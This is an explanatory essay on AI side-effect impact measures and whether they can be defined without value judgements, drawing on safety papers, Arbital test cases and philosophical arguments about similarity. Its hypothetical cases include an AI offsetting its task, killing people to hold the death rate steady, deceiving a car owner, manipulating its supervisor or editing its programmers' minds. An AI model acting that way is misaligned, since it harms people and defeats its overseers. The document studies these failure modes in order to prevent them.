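# Can an AI Impact Measure Avoid Value Judgements About What to Protect?

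## What an impact measure is and what a value judgement in it would be

An impact measure is a number that expresses how much an AI system's action or plan changes the world. The designer subtracts it from the system's reward, so when there are two ways to do the same task, the one that changes the world less scores higher. The idea comes from AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Most of the formal work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can define "how much the world has changed" without first deciding which changes matter.

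### Why penalize change at all

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot must carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the shortest route runs through it. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can foresee every such disruption. A reward function that depends only on the box gives everything else a weight of zero, so a system that maximizes it will do major damage for a tiny gain on the task.

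AI researchers met a similar difficulty in the 1960s, called the frame problem, which is that a description of an action has to specify what stays the same as well as what changes. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) draws a parallel with reward functions, which tend to cover the task and omit the much larger set of things the system should leave alone.

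The omissions become more dangerous as systems become more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that a system could satisfy the goal "cure this person's cancer" by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. A designer can prohibit killing, then imprisonment, then causing unhappiness, but the list must grow with the system's power. *Low impact*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, adds that such lists leave gaps as soon as the system can affect something new. This is why researchers have proposed penalizing all large changes, expecting the penalty to catch the harmful ones.

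That expectation rests on an assumption about values, though a weak one. Amodei and colleagues argue that a random change is more likely to be bad than good because the environment is already fairly well suited to human preferences. This seems right for an office or a living room, but it is much less convincing for a robot sent into a burning house.

### Baseline, deviation measure and penalty weight

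Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated the penalty into parts that a designer can choose independently. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the actual state of the world, and b is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d gives the distance between them. The penalty weight λ is how much task reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

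Suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the far door and loses 0.1 for every step. Going round the vase takes two more steps than going through it, and a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, so the penalty for breaking it is λ. The robot loses 0.2 by taking the detour, so it does so whenever λ is above 0.2. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. If the omelette also earns 10 points and the broken eggs also count as a deviation of 1, the robot gains by cooking as long as λ is below 10 (ignoring the penalty for steps). With any λ between 0.2 and 10, the robot therefore spares the vase but still makes the omelette, because it can reach the door without breaking the vase but can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. It does this even though the designer has told it nothing about the relative worth of vases and eggs.

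The usable range of weights may be narrow in practice. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it step by step may go straight from a robot that stands still to one that does harm. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance function hidden from the agent. That function represented the designer's true preferences, so information about what people want reached the system, though only through the tuning.

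Three baselines are common. The simplest is the starting state, but it penalizes changes that the robot did not cause. Shah and colleagues put a moving toy train in the vase room, and a robot penalized for any departure from the starting state immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. An inaction baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The train would have moved anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for its movement. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which nobody ever switched the AI on. The third choice, the stepwise inaction baseline, is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing in place of its latest action only. This removes an incentive for offsetting, in which a robot under the plain inaction baseline may collect its reward and then undo the result to bring the world back towards the baseline.

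Deviation measures vary more widely. The simplest add up the differences between two descriptions of the world. Others depend on what the agent could still do from each state. Relative reachability penalizes the agent when it can no longer reach states that it could otherwise have reached. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), penalizes changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

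### Value-laden and value-agnostic

Much of the debate relies on a definition that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in the Arbital entry *value laden*. A category is value-laden if an agent would need a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires to draw its boundary reliably. The entry's example is a cancer cure with side effects. A 5% rise in the patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone is probably unimportant, but most people would consider a 5% rise in her serotonin important if it altered her emotional state. A system with an excellent model of human biology could predict both of these small changes in blood chemistry without being able to tell which one matters, because that depends on what people care about.

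"Important side effect" is thus a value-laden category, but it does not follow that "side effect" is one too. Yudkowsky suggests that the wider category may be simpler, just as a library of every possible book contains less information than a library of one particular book. A boundary around all impacts would include everything people care about, along with much that they do not, and might need only a short description.

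In a 2021 episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan used the weather to illustrate the difficulty with this to Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. If an agent deliberately intervened in the climate and this sent a hurricane into a major city, that should surely count as a side effect. An agent that merely moves about also alters the weather, because the atmosphere amplifies small disturbances, but nobody would want to penalize it for that. Filan asked what separates such cases, other than that people care about one and not much about the other.

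The opposite term, value-agnostic, describes an impact measure defined without any information about what people want. It was proposed in 2018 as one of several requirements for a good impact measure, partly because researchers wanted a safeguard that would still work if attempts to teach a system human values failed. A measure of how many initially accessible states remain accessible would meet this requirement, but a neural network trained to output the amount of "bad change" between two states would not.

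The term applies to how a measure is defined, not to what it protects. A penalty on every object that the robot moves or breaks will save the vase, but it contains no information about whether anyone likes vases. The vase is therefore a poor test of neutrality, because value-laden and value-agnostic measures will both pass it. *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, a collection of such scenarios, treats the vase as the indispensable first case and expects almost anything presented as an impact measure to solve it.

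### Four places where a value judgement can enter

The most visible place for a value judgement in an impact measure is the list of protected variables, the quantities whose change the measure penalizes. A designer who lists vases, walls and sockets has decided what counts. Armstrong and Levinstein tried to make the list so long that no single choice on it would matter much. They proposed millions or even billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Their penalty is the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any particular combination of the variables' values. Nobody needs to care about Io itself, since the variables only serve as tripwires. The theory is that a system could hardly gain great power without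 disturbing some of them. Somebody must still select the variables and leave out some, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, but that exclusion is technical. A clearer sign of a value judgement is that Armstrong and Levinstein admit they are really after "no important impact", which is a value-laden phrase on Yudkowsky's definition.

Designers who agree on the list may still disagree about the weights. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste released, with a kilogram of oxygen counting the same as a kilogram of poison. The system therefore looks for the reaction that releases the least waste for its output, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would release a larger amount of something harmless. Changing λ does not help, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the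 risk in place. Equal weights require no information about what people want, so a measure that uses them can still be called value-agnostic, but it can favor the more harmful outcome in cases like this one. Krakovna and colleagues give every state equal weight in relative reachability, but note that people value access to some states much more than to others.

A value judgement can also enter through the designer's choice of how to describe the world when counting change. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is constant in one description and constantly changing in another. Similarly, a broken vase counts as no change if the robot's description of the room records only its own position and that of the box, but as hundreds of changes if the description tracks every fragment. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) imagine an AI whose actions shift the Earth's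 balance very slightly and so alter the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If the measure counts displaced mass, the death of every human being would be trivial by comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that the designer has to specify what is relevant to humans, although the example strictly shows only that displaced mass is a bad choice.

Choosing a baseline takes judgement, though this is easy to overlook in the vase room, where a robot that stands still harms nobody. Lindner and colleagues observe that a self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will crash, so a designer who wants a safe baseline must first determine what safe driving is. Krakovna and colleagues consider a car on a winding road. If the default outcome is always a crash, the measure will not penalize the system for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road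 would be a better default, but somebody has to choose it, and it is hard to define in a way that carries over to other tasks.

### Judgements written in and judgements learned

A value judgement in any of these places need not come from the designer. Shah and colleagues had their robot infer it from the condition of the room. Before the robot arrives, a person called Alice has walked about the room, and the vase is still intact. The algorithm simulates how Alice would have acted under each reward function she might have had, assuming that she usually but not always chooses the better action. It then selects the reward function that makes the observed room most probable. An intact vase where a careless person would have walked is evidence that Alice wanted it intact. The carpet is much weaker evidence, because it would look the same whatever she thought of it. The robot then goes round the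 vase, although its instructions do not mention vases.

The designers still influenced what the robot could value. They gave it a model of how the room works and a short set of features to which it could attach value, including the number of broken vases. The inference can also fail. When Shah and colleagues placed the vase far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken, and told the robot where she had started, the robot could infer nothing about her wishes from the intact vase, and it broke the vase.

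Amodei and colleagues suggest instead learning one penalty from training on many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A penalty learned from Alice's room is value-laden in Yudkowsky's sense, because it depends on information about what people want, but nobody had to decide in advance that vases matter. An impact measure may therefore not need a designer to decide what to protect, even if it can't do without values.

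### The main answers

The best-known support for the view that neutrality is attainable comes from Turner and colleagues, who report that AUP produces cautious but still effective behaviour even when its other goals are random and carry no information about the correct one. Victoria Krakovna told the AXRP podcast that a measure probably cannot be both value-agnostic and useful, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. Some participants in the online discussions that began in 2018 would rely on natural variables, which are quantities, such as the nitrogen content of the atmosphere, that very different observers would pick out whatever their goals. Others consider neutrality unimportant, provided that an impact measure is easier to build than a full account of human values. They could use a fallback described on Arbital, in which the measure only ranks a plan's effects by size so that human operators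 can check the largest.

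## Test cases about nitrogen, population and clean-up

Much of the argument over protected variables goes back to a 2018 online exchange about two imaginary AI systems, one that digs diamond mines and one that cools a data centre. The exchange began as a dispute over offsetting. A researcher developing AUP had published the list of requirements for impact measures that included a value-agnostic definition, and the list also included a requirement that a measure should never give the agent a reason to offset. The researcher no longer endorses the list as a way of grading measures.

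The list's author took an example from Krakovna and colleagues. A vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent is rewarded for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under a plain inaction baseline the intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can therefore collect its reward, put the vase back on the belt and let it break.

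### Should an agent restore what it has destroyed?

A critic replied that people would want some offsetting. If an agent has turned the whole Earth into diamond mines and then notices that there are no humans left, surely it should put them back. Or suppose a system's plan for cooling a data centre would double the nitrogen in the atmosphere, but the system could cheaply build machines that return the nitrogen to its normal level and do nothing else that seems crazy. The critic thought it should build them.

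The list's author would prefer that the agent not dig up the Earth at all, and proposed measuring impact throughout its actions instead of only comparing the end result with the baseline. The nitrogen plan seemed more reasonable, provided the machines did not fail. An agent should be free to make a plan that would be harmful if one component were missing, but it should not be able to disguise a harmful plan with a clever offset.

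The critic agreed that the course of action matters, but wanted impact to measure how different the world is from normal worlds. This would make an agent conservative about the number of humans and the amount of nitrogen in the air. The author objected that if a destroyed and restored Earth counts as low impact, then anything does, as long as a clean-up follows. The author also rejected programming these variables into the measure.

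The critic then clarified that no agent should turn the Earth into mines without consulting humans in detail, but that if one has already done so, restoring the humans is the correct low-impact choice, and a measure that discourages it is flawed. The critic was unsure whether a designer should write population and nitrogen into the measure, and asked only that the agent end up conservative about them. The author answered that the low-impact choice should hardly depend on when someone switches the agent on, and that the agent should dig a few mines with little disruption, leaving no mess to clean up.

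That answer misses the critic's point, which concerned an agent that has already made the mess. It also leaves open what "along the whole course" means, and this turns out to matter a good deal. Take the human population as the only protected variable and set it at 8 billion. The agent empties the Earth and then either leaves it empty or restores the population after ten years. Over fifty years, three ways of counting give these penalties:

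| Way of counting | Earth stays empty | Humans restored after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the baseline at the end | 8 | 0 |
| Sum of all changes along the way | 8 | 16 |
| Difference from the baseline, added up year by year | 400 | 80 |

If the measure counts only the final state, the agent receives no penalty, as the author feared. If it adds up every change, it penalizes restoring humanity twice as much as leaving the planet empty, which is the flaw the critic complained of. The yearly sum avoids both problems. It penalizes the mining heavily even if a clean-up follows, but still favors the clean-up once the mining has happened. The two sides therefore disagreed less than it seemed, at least in this case.

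However, someone still has to choose what to count. All three rows use only the number of people, so 8 billion new people would score the same as the original 8 billion. The critic wanted the agent to restore the world "along the dimension of" living beings, but the agent has also moved an enormous amount of rock. If a measure gives rock and people similar weight and the holes are easier to fill than the people are to restore, the agent will fill the holes first. Insisting that it restore the people is a value judgement.

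The collection of test cases that begins with the vase includes a more realistic version of the problem. A system has the task of building a working nuclear power plant. The plant is nearly complete and will soon start up, but the system has not yet added the safety features. If it stops now, the plant will emit dangerous radiation. People would obviously want it to finish the job. A stepwise inaction baseline can discourage this, because doing nothing now leads to a leak and preventing the leak therefore counts as a change. The same baseline that stops the agent from putting the vase back on the belt can also stop it from making its own power plant safe.

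A designer can tell these two cases apart without asking what people want. Saving the vase was the agent's task, while the radiation is a by-product of the task. A designer who knew only the task could forbid the agent from undoing the result it was sent to achieve and let it undo everything else. But most tasks have further consequences, and it is not obvious which of them count as part of the result.

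### Clean-up planned in advance

The nitrogen machines differ from the restoration of humanity because the system plans them before it does any damage. The person who wrote the requirements had already worried about this. An agent might build a device that, at the press of a button, lifts the vase off the belt and later puts it back. The agent would collect its reward without needing to act again. Some people had suggested that a cancer cure which kills the patient when she would have died anyway is the same kind of offset. The requirements' author was not sure, because the later effects of an action do not separate cleanly into a benefit and an offset.

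A ban on all such planning would be too strict. An agent could hardly build a self-driving car to take someone to work if the measure judged each movement of the car separately from the rest of the plan. But if the measure allows every offset that the agent arranges beforehand, the original abuse becomes possible again. The author wanted a measure without values, but acknowledged this "seemingly value-laden boundary" and hoped there might be a way around it, without offering one.

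The list also requires a measure to penalize any plan that would have a large impact if someone shut the agent down halfway through, which partly helps. If the nitrogen machines run only while the agent is running, the plan fails this test, but a cooling method that never releases the nitrogen passes. The test doesn't refer to what people want, but it works only if the measure already treats a doubling of nitrogen as a large change.

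### Nitrogen and neurons

A third participant in the exchange questioned that assumption. They argued that the requirements were meant to find a safety measure without value-laden concepts, and that nitrogen seemed an arbitrary thing to protect. The AI's actions change the air, but they also change the neurons of everyone who now knows that the AI exists. A designer who wants the nitrogen restored but the neurons left as they are has introduced values, which defeats the purpose. The participant agreed that the AI should restore the nitrogen, but considered it a separate question whether an impact measure should make it do so.

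An AI that treated neurons the same way as nitrogen would be alarming. Arbital's list of foreseeable difficulties includes a case in which the AI edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had ignored its task. Everyone in the exchange would presumably want to rule this out, but they disagree about whether a rule can do so without information about what people want.

One possible measure of impact is the quantity of matter an event changes. Nitrogen already makes up about 78% of the air, so doubling it would mean adding roughly four thousand trillion tonnes of gas, while learning that an AI exists rearranges very little matter. A measure based on mass therefore gives the right answer about the neurons. But the same reasoning would be disastrous elsewhere, because it would also treat the death of everyone on Earth as a small event, as Naiff and Goel's example of the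 shifted planets showed.

### Curing cancer without changing the death rate

The problem is clearer in the Arbital cases, where the task has further consequences that people would welcome or at least accept. Suppose someone asks an AI to cure cancer and to keep the world as close as possible to how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. The cure reduces the annual number of deaths below that baseline, so the AI kills enough other people to bring the number back up.

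People would allow the patients to notice that they are well, the hospitals to lose income and the world's population to rise, but they would forbid the killings. This counts against trying to make an AI safe by making it conservative about how many humans exist, since this AI kills people in order to hold that number steady. The designer could remove the motive by penalizing falls in population and ignoring rises. But the designer would have to know that people regard a fall as worse than a rise, which is information about what people want.

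A better repair is to track individuals instead of the total population. Suppose the cure saves ten million people a year and the AI kills ten million others. A measure based only on the total shows no deviation. A measure that tracks individuals shows a deviation of twenty million, because ten million people are alive who would have died and ten million are dead who would have lived. Without the killings, the deviation would be only ten million. The AI therefore has a reason not to kill anyone, and the measure doesn't need to include a rule that death is bad. In this case, a value-free rule does separate the allowed change from the forbidden one, though somebody had to decide to track individual people.

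### Pink cars and the usual consequences of a task

In another case, the AI's task is to paint all cars pink. People will gasp and ask what happened when they see the cars, and nobody would want the AI to prevent this by interfering with their eyesight. But the AI might have applied the paint with tiny self-replicating machines that keep multiplying after the last car is pink and eat some bystanders.

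A designer might try to exempt all consequences of the completed task from the penalty. The car owners' surprise would then go unpenalized, but so would the spread of the machines, because both follow from how the AI painted the cars. The designer could exempt only the acceptable consequences, but deciding which ones are acceptable requires a value judgement. As Arbital points out, relying on such judgements would lose the simplicity that made low impact attractive.

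Asking which consequences are reversible does not help either. In the test case collection's version of the story, the owner looks at the car and posts a remark about it on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. This changes many computers and human minds in ways that the AI cannot easily undo, but the AI should still do nothing about it. A measure that requires the AI to finish the task and otherwise rewards keeping the world as similar as possible to one without the AI fails here, because it favors tricking the owner into not noticing the new color.

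Under the most promising rule on Arbital, an impact measure would penalize the rare consequences of a task and ignore the common ones. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice that it is pink, but only a few release machines that eat the neighbours. The same rule offers an answer to the objection about neurons. Almost any way of cooling a data centre leaves somebody knowing that an AI did it, but very few double the nitrogen in the air. The AI would therefore accept the change to that person's neurons and avoid doubling the nitrogen, without being told which of the two people care about.

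No one in these discussions says how to count the ways of painting a car. There may be a handful of ordinary paints and a billion possible designs for a replicating machine. If each design counts as a separate way, most ways are catastrophic. Counting the methods that people use would give the right answer, but people use ordinary paint partly because they would object to the alternatives, so the measure would depend on their preferences. Some other way of counting may make the rule free of values, but nobody has supplied one.

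### Shutting down a nuclear plant

The rule about usual consequences has trouble with the nuclear plant that an AI has to shut down, even if someone solves the problem of counting. People would forbid a release of radioactivity and would be delighted with a cleaner shutdown than usual. Suppose that most ways of shutting down a plant release a little radioactivity. If the measure penalizes any departure from the usual result, a perfectly clean shutdown scores worse than a slightly dirty one. If it penalizes only what exceeds the usual amount, the AI has no reason to prefer the clean shutdown. Arbital suggests that people would want the AI to err on the side of preventing a release.

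An ordinary inaction baseline does better here. If the AI had done nothing, the plant would have kept running without a leak, so any release adds to the deviation. But this baseline also gives the AI a reason to hide the color of the cars. A designer could combine the two baselines by not penalizing an effect that matches either the usual result or the result of inaction. This would remove the AI's incentive to deceive the car owners, but also its incentive to prevent an ordinary leak.

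Size alone can't separate acceptable effects from unacceptable ones either. Arbital's list of acceptable effects includes a well-used AI lowering the probability that some hostile AI later consumes whole galaxies, which is a larger effect than all the others combined. A measure that penalized this change could lead the AI to offset it, for instance by setting up devices that create hostile AIs at random. The entry on low impact concludes that it is difficult, but might still be possible, for a generic measure to classify all these effects correctly without further information about values.

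### Which variables describe the weather

Following individuals helped with the cancer cure, but a finer description is not always safer. In the collection's own data centre case, the system can cool the building in the normal way or bring about a new ice age, which cools it more efficiently. In a chaotic atmosphere, either choice will eventually change the position and speed of practically every air molecule, so a measure that follows molecules assigns about the same impact to both. The collection's compiler suggests using either the average motion of the molecules in each region, which would reveal the ice age, or the features humans use to describe the world.

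A description can also be too coarse. In a companion case, the system could send hurricanes into the industrial nations to destroy their ability to emit the greenhouse gases that make the building hard to cool. The total number of hurricanes stays roughly the same, because some that would otherwise have formed do not. Normal cooling also moves hurricanes, but they hit uninhabited land of little economic value. Counting hurricanes would not distinguish the two plans. Mapping where they land would, but the designer must still explain why a storm over a city counts for more than one over empty land.

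One way to avoid that explanation is to penalize only the effects that the system can foresee. This separates the two plans without any reference to cities, because the system knows where the deliberate hurricanes will strike but cannot predict the storms that result from running a cooling fan. It also partly answers Filan's question to Krakovna about deliberate and accidental changes in the weather. But Arbital raises the serious objection that such a measure might let an AI release poison into the environment as long as it does not know who will be hurt. The designer could reply that the number of victims is foreseeable even if their identities are not. But then the measure has to track totals instead of individuals, and tracking individuals was what prevented the killings after the cancer cure.

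A designer could include both totals and individuals, and keep adding descriptions as new cases come up. But the designer could probably tell when to stop only by checking whether the AI now does what people want. Human wishes would then have guided the choice of variables, even if they don't appear in the finished measure, much as Krakovna and colleagues used the hidden performance function to choose their penalty weight.

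### What follows when a measure fails a test

A test case can refute a particular rule, and several of the rules above have serious flaws. Nobody should instruct a powerful AI to cure cancer while keeping the annual number of deaths what it would otherwise have been. One clear example is enough to show this, even an imaginary one, because the rule itself would lead the AI to kill people.

The refutation depends on agreement about what the AI should have done, and people sometimes disagree. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that cooks breakfast for Charlie, a fickle voter who will decide an election. If he eats apricots, as he would have done without the AI, he will vote for Alice. If he gets the biscuits he prefers, he will vote for Bob. Armstrong and Levinstein want the AI to serve biscuits, because many minor events could swing such a close election. The collection's compiler is less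 sure, because an AI that is allowed to tip every close decision could have a great deal of influence over the world. An AI using an impact measure would typically serve apricots, and people can disagree about whether that is a failure. The compiler concedes that at least one case in the collection probably has a wrong official answer or is incoherent.

Even an undisputed failure is evidence against only the rules that produce it. The compiler once wrote that all published methods, in their default form, would lead an AI to manipulate its supervisor into assigning tasks with less impact. A reader suggested that most measures with a stepwise inaction baseline would pass this test. The compiler defended the claim, then withdrew the defence after noticing that many of these measures make a different comparison from the one assumed. That claim covered a short list of methods that anyone could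 look up. The claim that no value-agnostic measure can work also covers rules nobody has written yet, so it needs a general argument, such as the one critics have built around the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

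## Why the distance between two worlds depends on how they are described

A more basic argument comes from philosophy and doesn't depend on any particular AI system. The obvious way to measure the difference between two states of the world is to count what has changed, which requires first deciding what to count. Two people who decide differently can agree on every fact about two plans and still disagree about which changes more.

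### Three clocks

Suppose a house has clocks in the hall, kitchen and study, and let x, y and z be their states in that order, with 0 for right and 1 for an hour fast. The baseline is 000. Plan A puts only the hall clock forward, giving 100, and plan B puts all three forward, giving 111. A measure that counts changed variables scores plan A at 1 and plan B at 3, which favors A.

Someone else might record whether the hall clock is fast, whether the kitchen clock disagrees with it ("x differs from y"), and whether the study clock disagrees with it ("x differs from z"). Under this description, Plan A changes all three variables, because the hall clock is fast and both other clocks disagree with it. Plan B changes only the first, because the clocks still agree.

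| | x, y, z | x, "x differs from y", "x differs from z" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 000 | 000 |
| Plan A | 100 (one change) | 111 (three changes) |
| Plan B | 111 (three changes) | 100 (one change) |

The two descriptions contain the same information, since each can be worked out from the other. The second also has a practical use. Three wrong clocks are worse than one wrong clock for someone who wants to know the time, but an engineer who has to keep three computers synchronized may care more about whether their clocks agree.

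Adjusting the weights does not remove this dependence on the description. If the designer records the clocks separately, plan B changes everything that plan A changes and more, so B scores worse under any positive weights. If the designer records disagreements between the clocks instead, A scores worse for the same reason.

Three yes-or-no variables allow eight possible worlds, and a complete description gives each world its own three-digit label. There are 40,320 ways to assign the labels. Plan A changes fewer digits than plan B in 14,400 of them, more in another 14,400, and the same number in the remaining 11,520. Averaging over all possible descriptions therefore favors neither plan.

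Continuous quantities have the same problem. Suppose plan A raises the air pressure in one room by 3 units, and plan B raises it by 2 units in both that room and the room next door. Adding up the changes room by room gives 3 for A and 4 for B. A designer could instead record the pressure in the first room and the difference between the rooms, which determines how hard the air pushes on the door between them. The totals are then 6 for A and 2 for B.

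### Counting every property

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that counting shared properties cannot measure similarity, because every pair of things shares the same number of properties. If he is right, we cannot avoid choosing a description of two worlds by counting every property they do or do not share. Satosi Watanabe had already proved a version of Goodman's claim, which he called the theorem of the ugly duckling. If the number of shared properties measured similarity, the duckling in Hans Christian Andersen's story would resemble a swan exactly as much as two swans resemble each other.

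Blumson sets out the proof in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* It starts with descriptions so specific that each thing fits exactly one of them. For the clocks, these are the eight combinations from 000 to 111. Every other property amounts to a list of these combinations. "Exactly one clock is fast", for example, is the list 100, 010, 001. Each combination is either on a list or not, so n combinations give 2ⁿ properties.

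Two different things share a property if its list includes both of their combinations. The other n − 2 combinations may be on the list or off it, so the two things share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. By the same reasoning, each has 2ⁿ⁻² properties that the other lacks. These numbers are the same for any two different things.

The eight clock worlds have 256 properties. Plan A removes 64 of the baseline's properties and adds 64 new ones, for a total of 128 changes. Plan B also makes 128 changes, as does every other departure from the baseline. A measure that counted all properties would be perfectly value-agnostic but useless as a penalty, because the agent would receive the full penalty for its first tiny change and no more for any later change, however harmful.

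Blumson regards the conclusion about similarity as absurd and looks for the faulty assumption. It does not always help to hold, as some philosophers do, that only certain predicates correspond to genuine properties. If only properties that something actually has are genuine, every pair of things still shares the same number of them. If only the most specific properties are genuine, no two different things have any in common. Blumson's solution is to weight properties by how natural or important they are.

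Goodman considered weighting properties by importance but found this too unstable, because importance changes with people's interests. At an airport, the pilot cares about the weight of the luggage, while the passengers care about who owns it and where it is going, so which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them.

Goodman also pointed out that once someone has said in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. To say that two bags are similar in having the same owner is just to say that they have the same owner. The same seems true of impact. If a designer defines low impact as few changes to a list of variables, calling an agent low-impact just means that it changes few of those variables. The designer therefore can't use the concept of impact to decide what belongs on the list.

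### Hot, rainy and windy

David Miller's 1974 argument has almost the same structure as the clock example. Miller was criticizing the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to say that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Suppose the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicts cold, rainy and windy and makes one mistake, while another predicts cold, dry and still and makes three.

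Miller then defined weather as "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and as "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. In these terms, the actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The forecaster who predicted cold, rainy and windy weather is now wrong on all three counts, while the one who predicted cold, dry and still weather is wrong only about the heat.

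In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, Raclavský rejects Miller's demand that a theory's closeness to the truth should stay the same when the theory is translated from one set of concepts into another. If Raclavský is right, people can sensibly compare false theories once they have chosen their concepts. That may be good enough for science, but the designer of an impact measure still has to choose which concepts to use.

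Goodman, Watanabe and Miller were not writing about impact measures, so applying their arguments here is an inference, but a small one, because a deviation measure measures how dissimilar two worlds are. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *AI Safety Gridworlds* without using the philosophical arguments. They judged that the penalties proposed by Amodei and colleagues and by Armstrong and Levinstein were both probably sensitive to the choice of variables and of distance measure, but did not present this as an experimental result.

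### A billion variables

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that using a long and varied list of variables would make the choice of description matter less. In their method, which they call coarse-graining, the designer sorts all possible worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell, and count as the same, if all the chosen variables have the same values in both.

If worlds were not grouped into cells, switching the AI on would always make the greatest possible difference. A fully specified world either contains the working AI or does not, so any world that is possible with the AI on is impossible with it off. Coarse-graining ignores this difference and, ideally, keeps larger ones. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, so Armstrong and Levinstein expect a longer list of variables to be much harder to evade. The variables can be defined roughly. For example,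 the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange could be defined as the signal on a particular wire, even in worlds where the exchange does not exist.

Whether this answers the argument from redescription depends on how the designer combines the variables. *Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a simple version that gives each variable a weight and adds up the deviations. This protects against a mistake about any single variable, since leaving the air pressure in Dhaka off a list of a billion would change almost nothing. But it doesn't protect against a different way of describing everything. With a million clocks instead of three, putting the hall clock forward is one change if the designer records each clock separately, but a million changes if the designer records the hall clock and whether each of the others agrees with it. So adding variables has widened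 the gap between the two counts.

Armstrong and Levinstein want the variables to be varied as well as numerous, so they might include both kinds. For the house with three clocks, the list would then have five variables: the three clocks and the two possible disagreements with the hall clock. Plan A and plan B would each change three of these, so the descriptions would no longer conflict, but counting changes would no longer distinguish the plans. Adding every other property to the list would lead to Watanabe's result.

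Armstrong and Levinstein's own penalty, the largest gap in probability that the AI causes for any one cell, works differently:

R = max over cells c of |P(c | AI on) − P(c | AI off)|

Relabelling the cells doesn't change R, so both descriptions of the clocks give the same value. But if the outcomes are certain, R is 1 for both plan A and plan B. The formula avoids the problem of redescription only by failing to distinguish small changes from large ones.

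Uncertainty about other variables can also shrink the penalty. Suppose the list contains one variable for whether any humans exist and ten that behave like fair coins. With the AI off, humans certainly exist, and the probability is spread evenly over 1,024 cells. If the AI kills everyone, the probability moves to 1,024 other cells, but the gap for any one cell is only 1/1,024, or about 0.001. With a billion noisy variables, the penalty for human extinction could practically vanish. A designer could fix this by comparing groups of cells, such as all the cells in which humans exist, which would bring the gap back up to 1. But a change in any other variable on the list would then also score 1 if it was certain to happen. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of their formula, but any version that ranks outcomes by size when they are certain has to treat some differences between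 cells as larger than others.

### Comparisons without a list of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein also proposed several measures that do not start from a list of physical quantities. One takes a large set of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds according to some goal, and calculates how much learning that the AI is on would change each function's expected score. The AI has low impact if none of these scores would change much. The designer has to choose the functions instead of the variables, and Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having an AI pick a class likely to include the goals that humans have or might have. In that form the measure is plainly value-laden, although the designer does not need to know which of the goals is correct.

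Another proposal defines low impact as being hard to detect. If no trace remains of someone who lived in London in the 19th century, that person probably had very little impact. For an AI, the measure is how many randomly chosen pieces of data about the world an ideal reasoner would need, perhaps 50 years later, to work out whether the AI was ever on. The more data the reasoner needs, the lower the impact.

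This requires no list of things to protect, but someone must still decide what counts as one piece of data. In the house with three clocks, a reasoner who looks at one clock at random has a one in three chance of detecting plan A and is certain to detect plan B. If the pieces of data are instead the hall clock's reading and its differences from the other two clocks, a reasoner who checks one at random is certain to detect A and has a one in three chance of detecting B.

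The most abstract proposal compares the shape of the range of likely futures with and without the AI. A powerful AI pursuing a single goal would probably concentrate the future on a few outcomes, while a world without it would remain open to many. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that statistics such as the mean and the variance depend on first choosing a measure of distance between worlds, and they hope that many natural distances would give similar results. They also consider the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions that doesn't need such a distance, but it is infinite here because the AI is certainly on in one distribution and certainly off in the other. They leave open whether another divergence would work, and warn that an AI might produce a future that passes the statistical test but is still devoted to its own goal.

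### Air currents and human lives

In 2019 Krakovna listed irrelevant factors first among her concerns about impact measures. Most of what physically happens in the world, such as heat loss, air circulation and the movement of molecules, doesn't interest people. A measure that gives every physical event equal weight will mostly measure things that nobody cares about.

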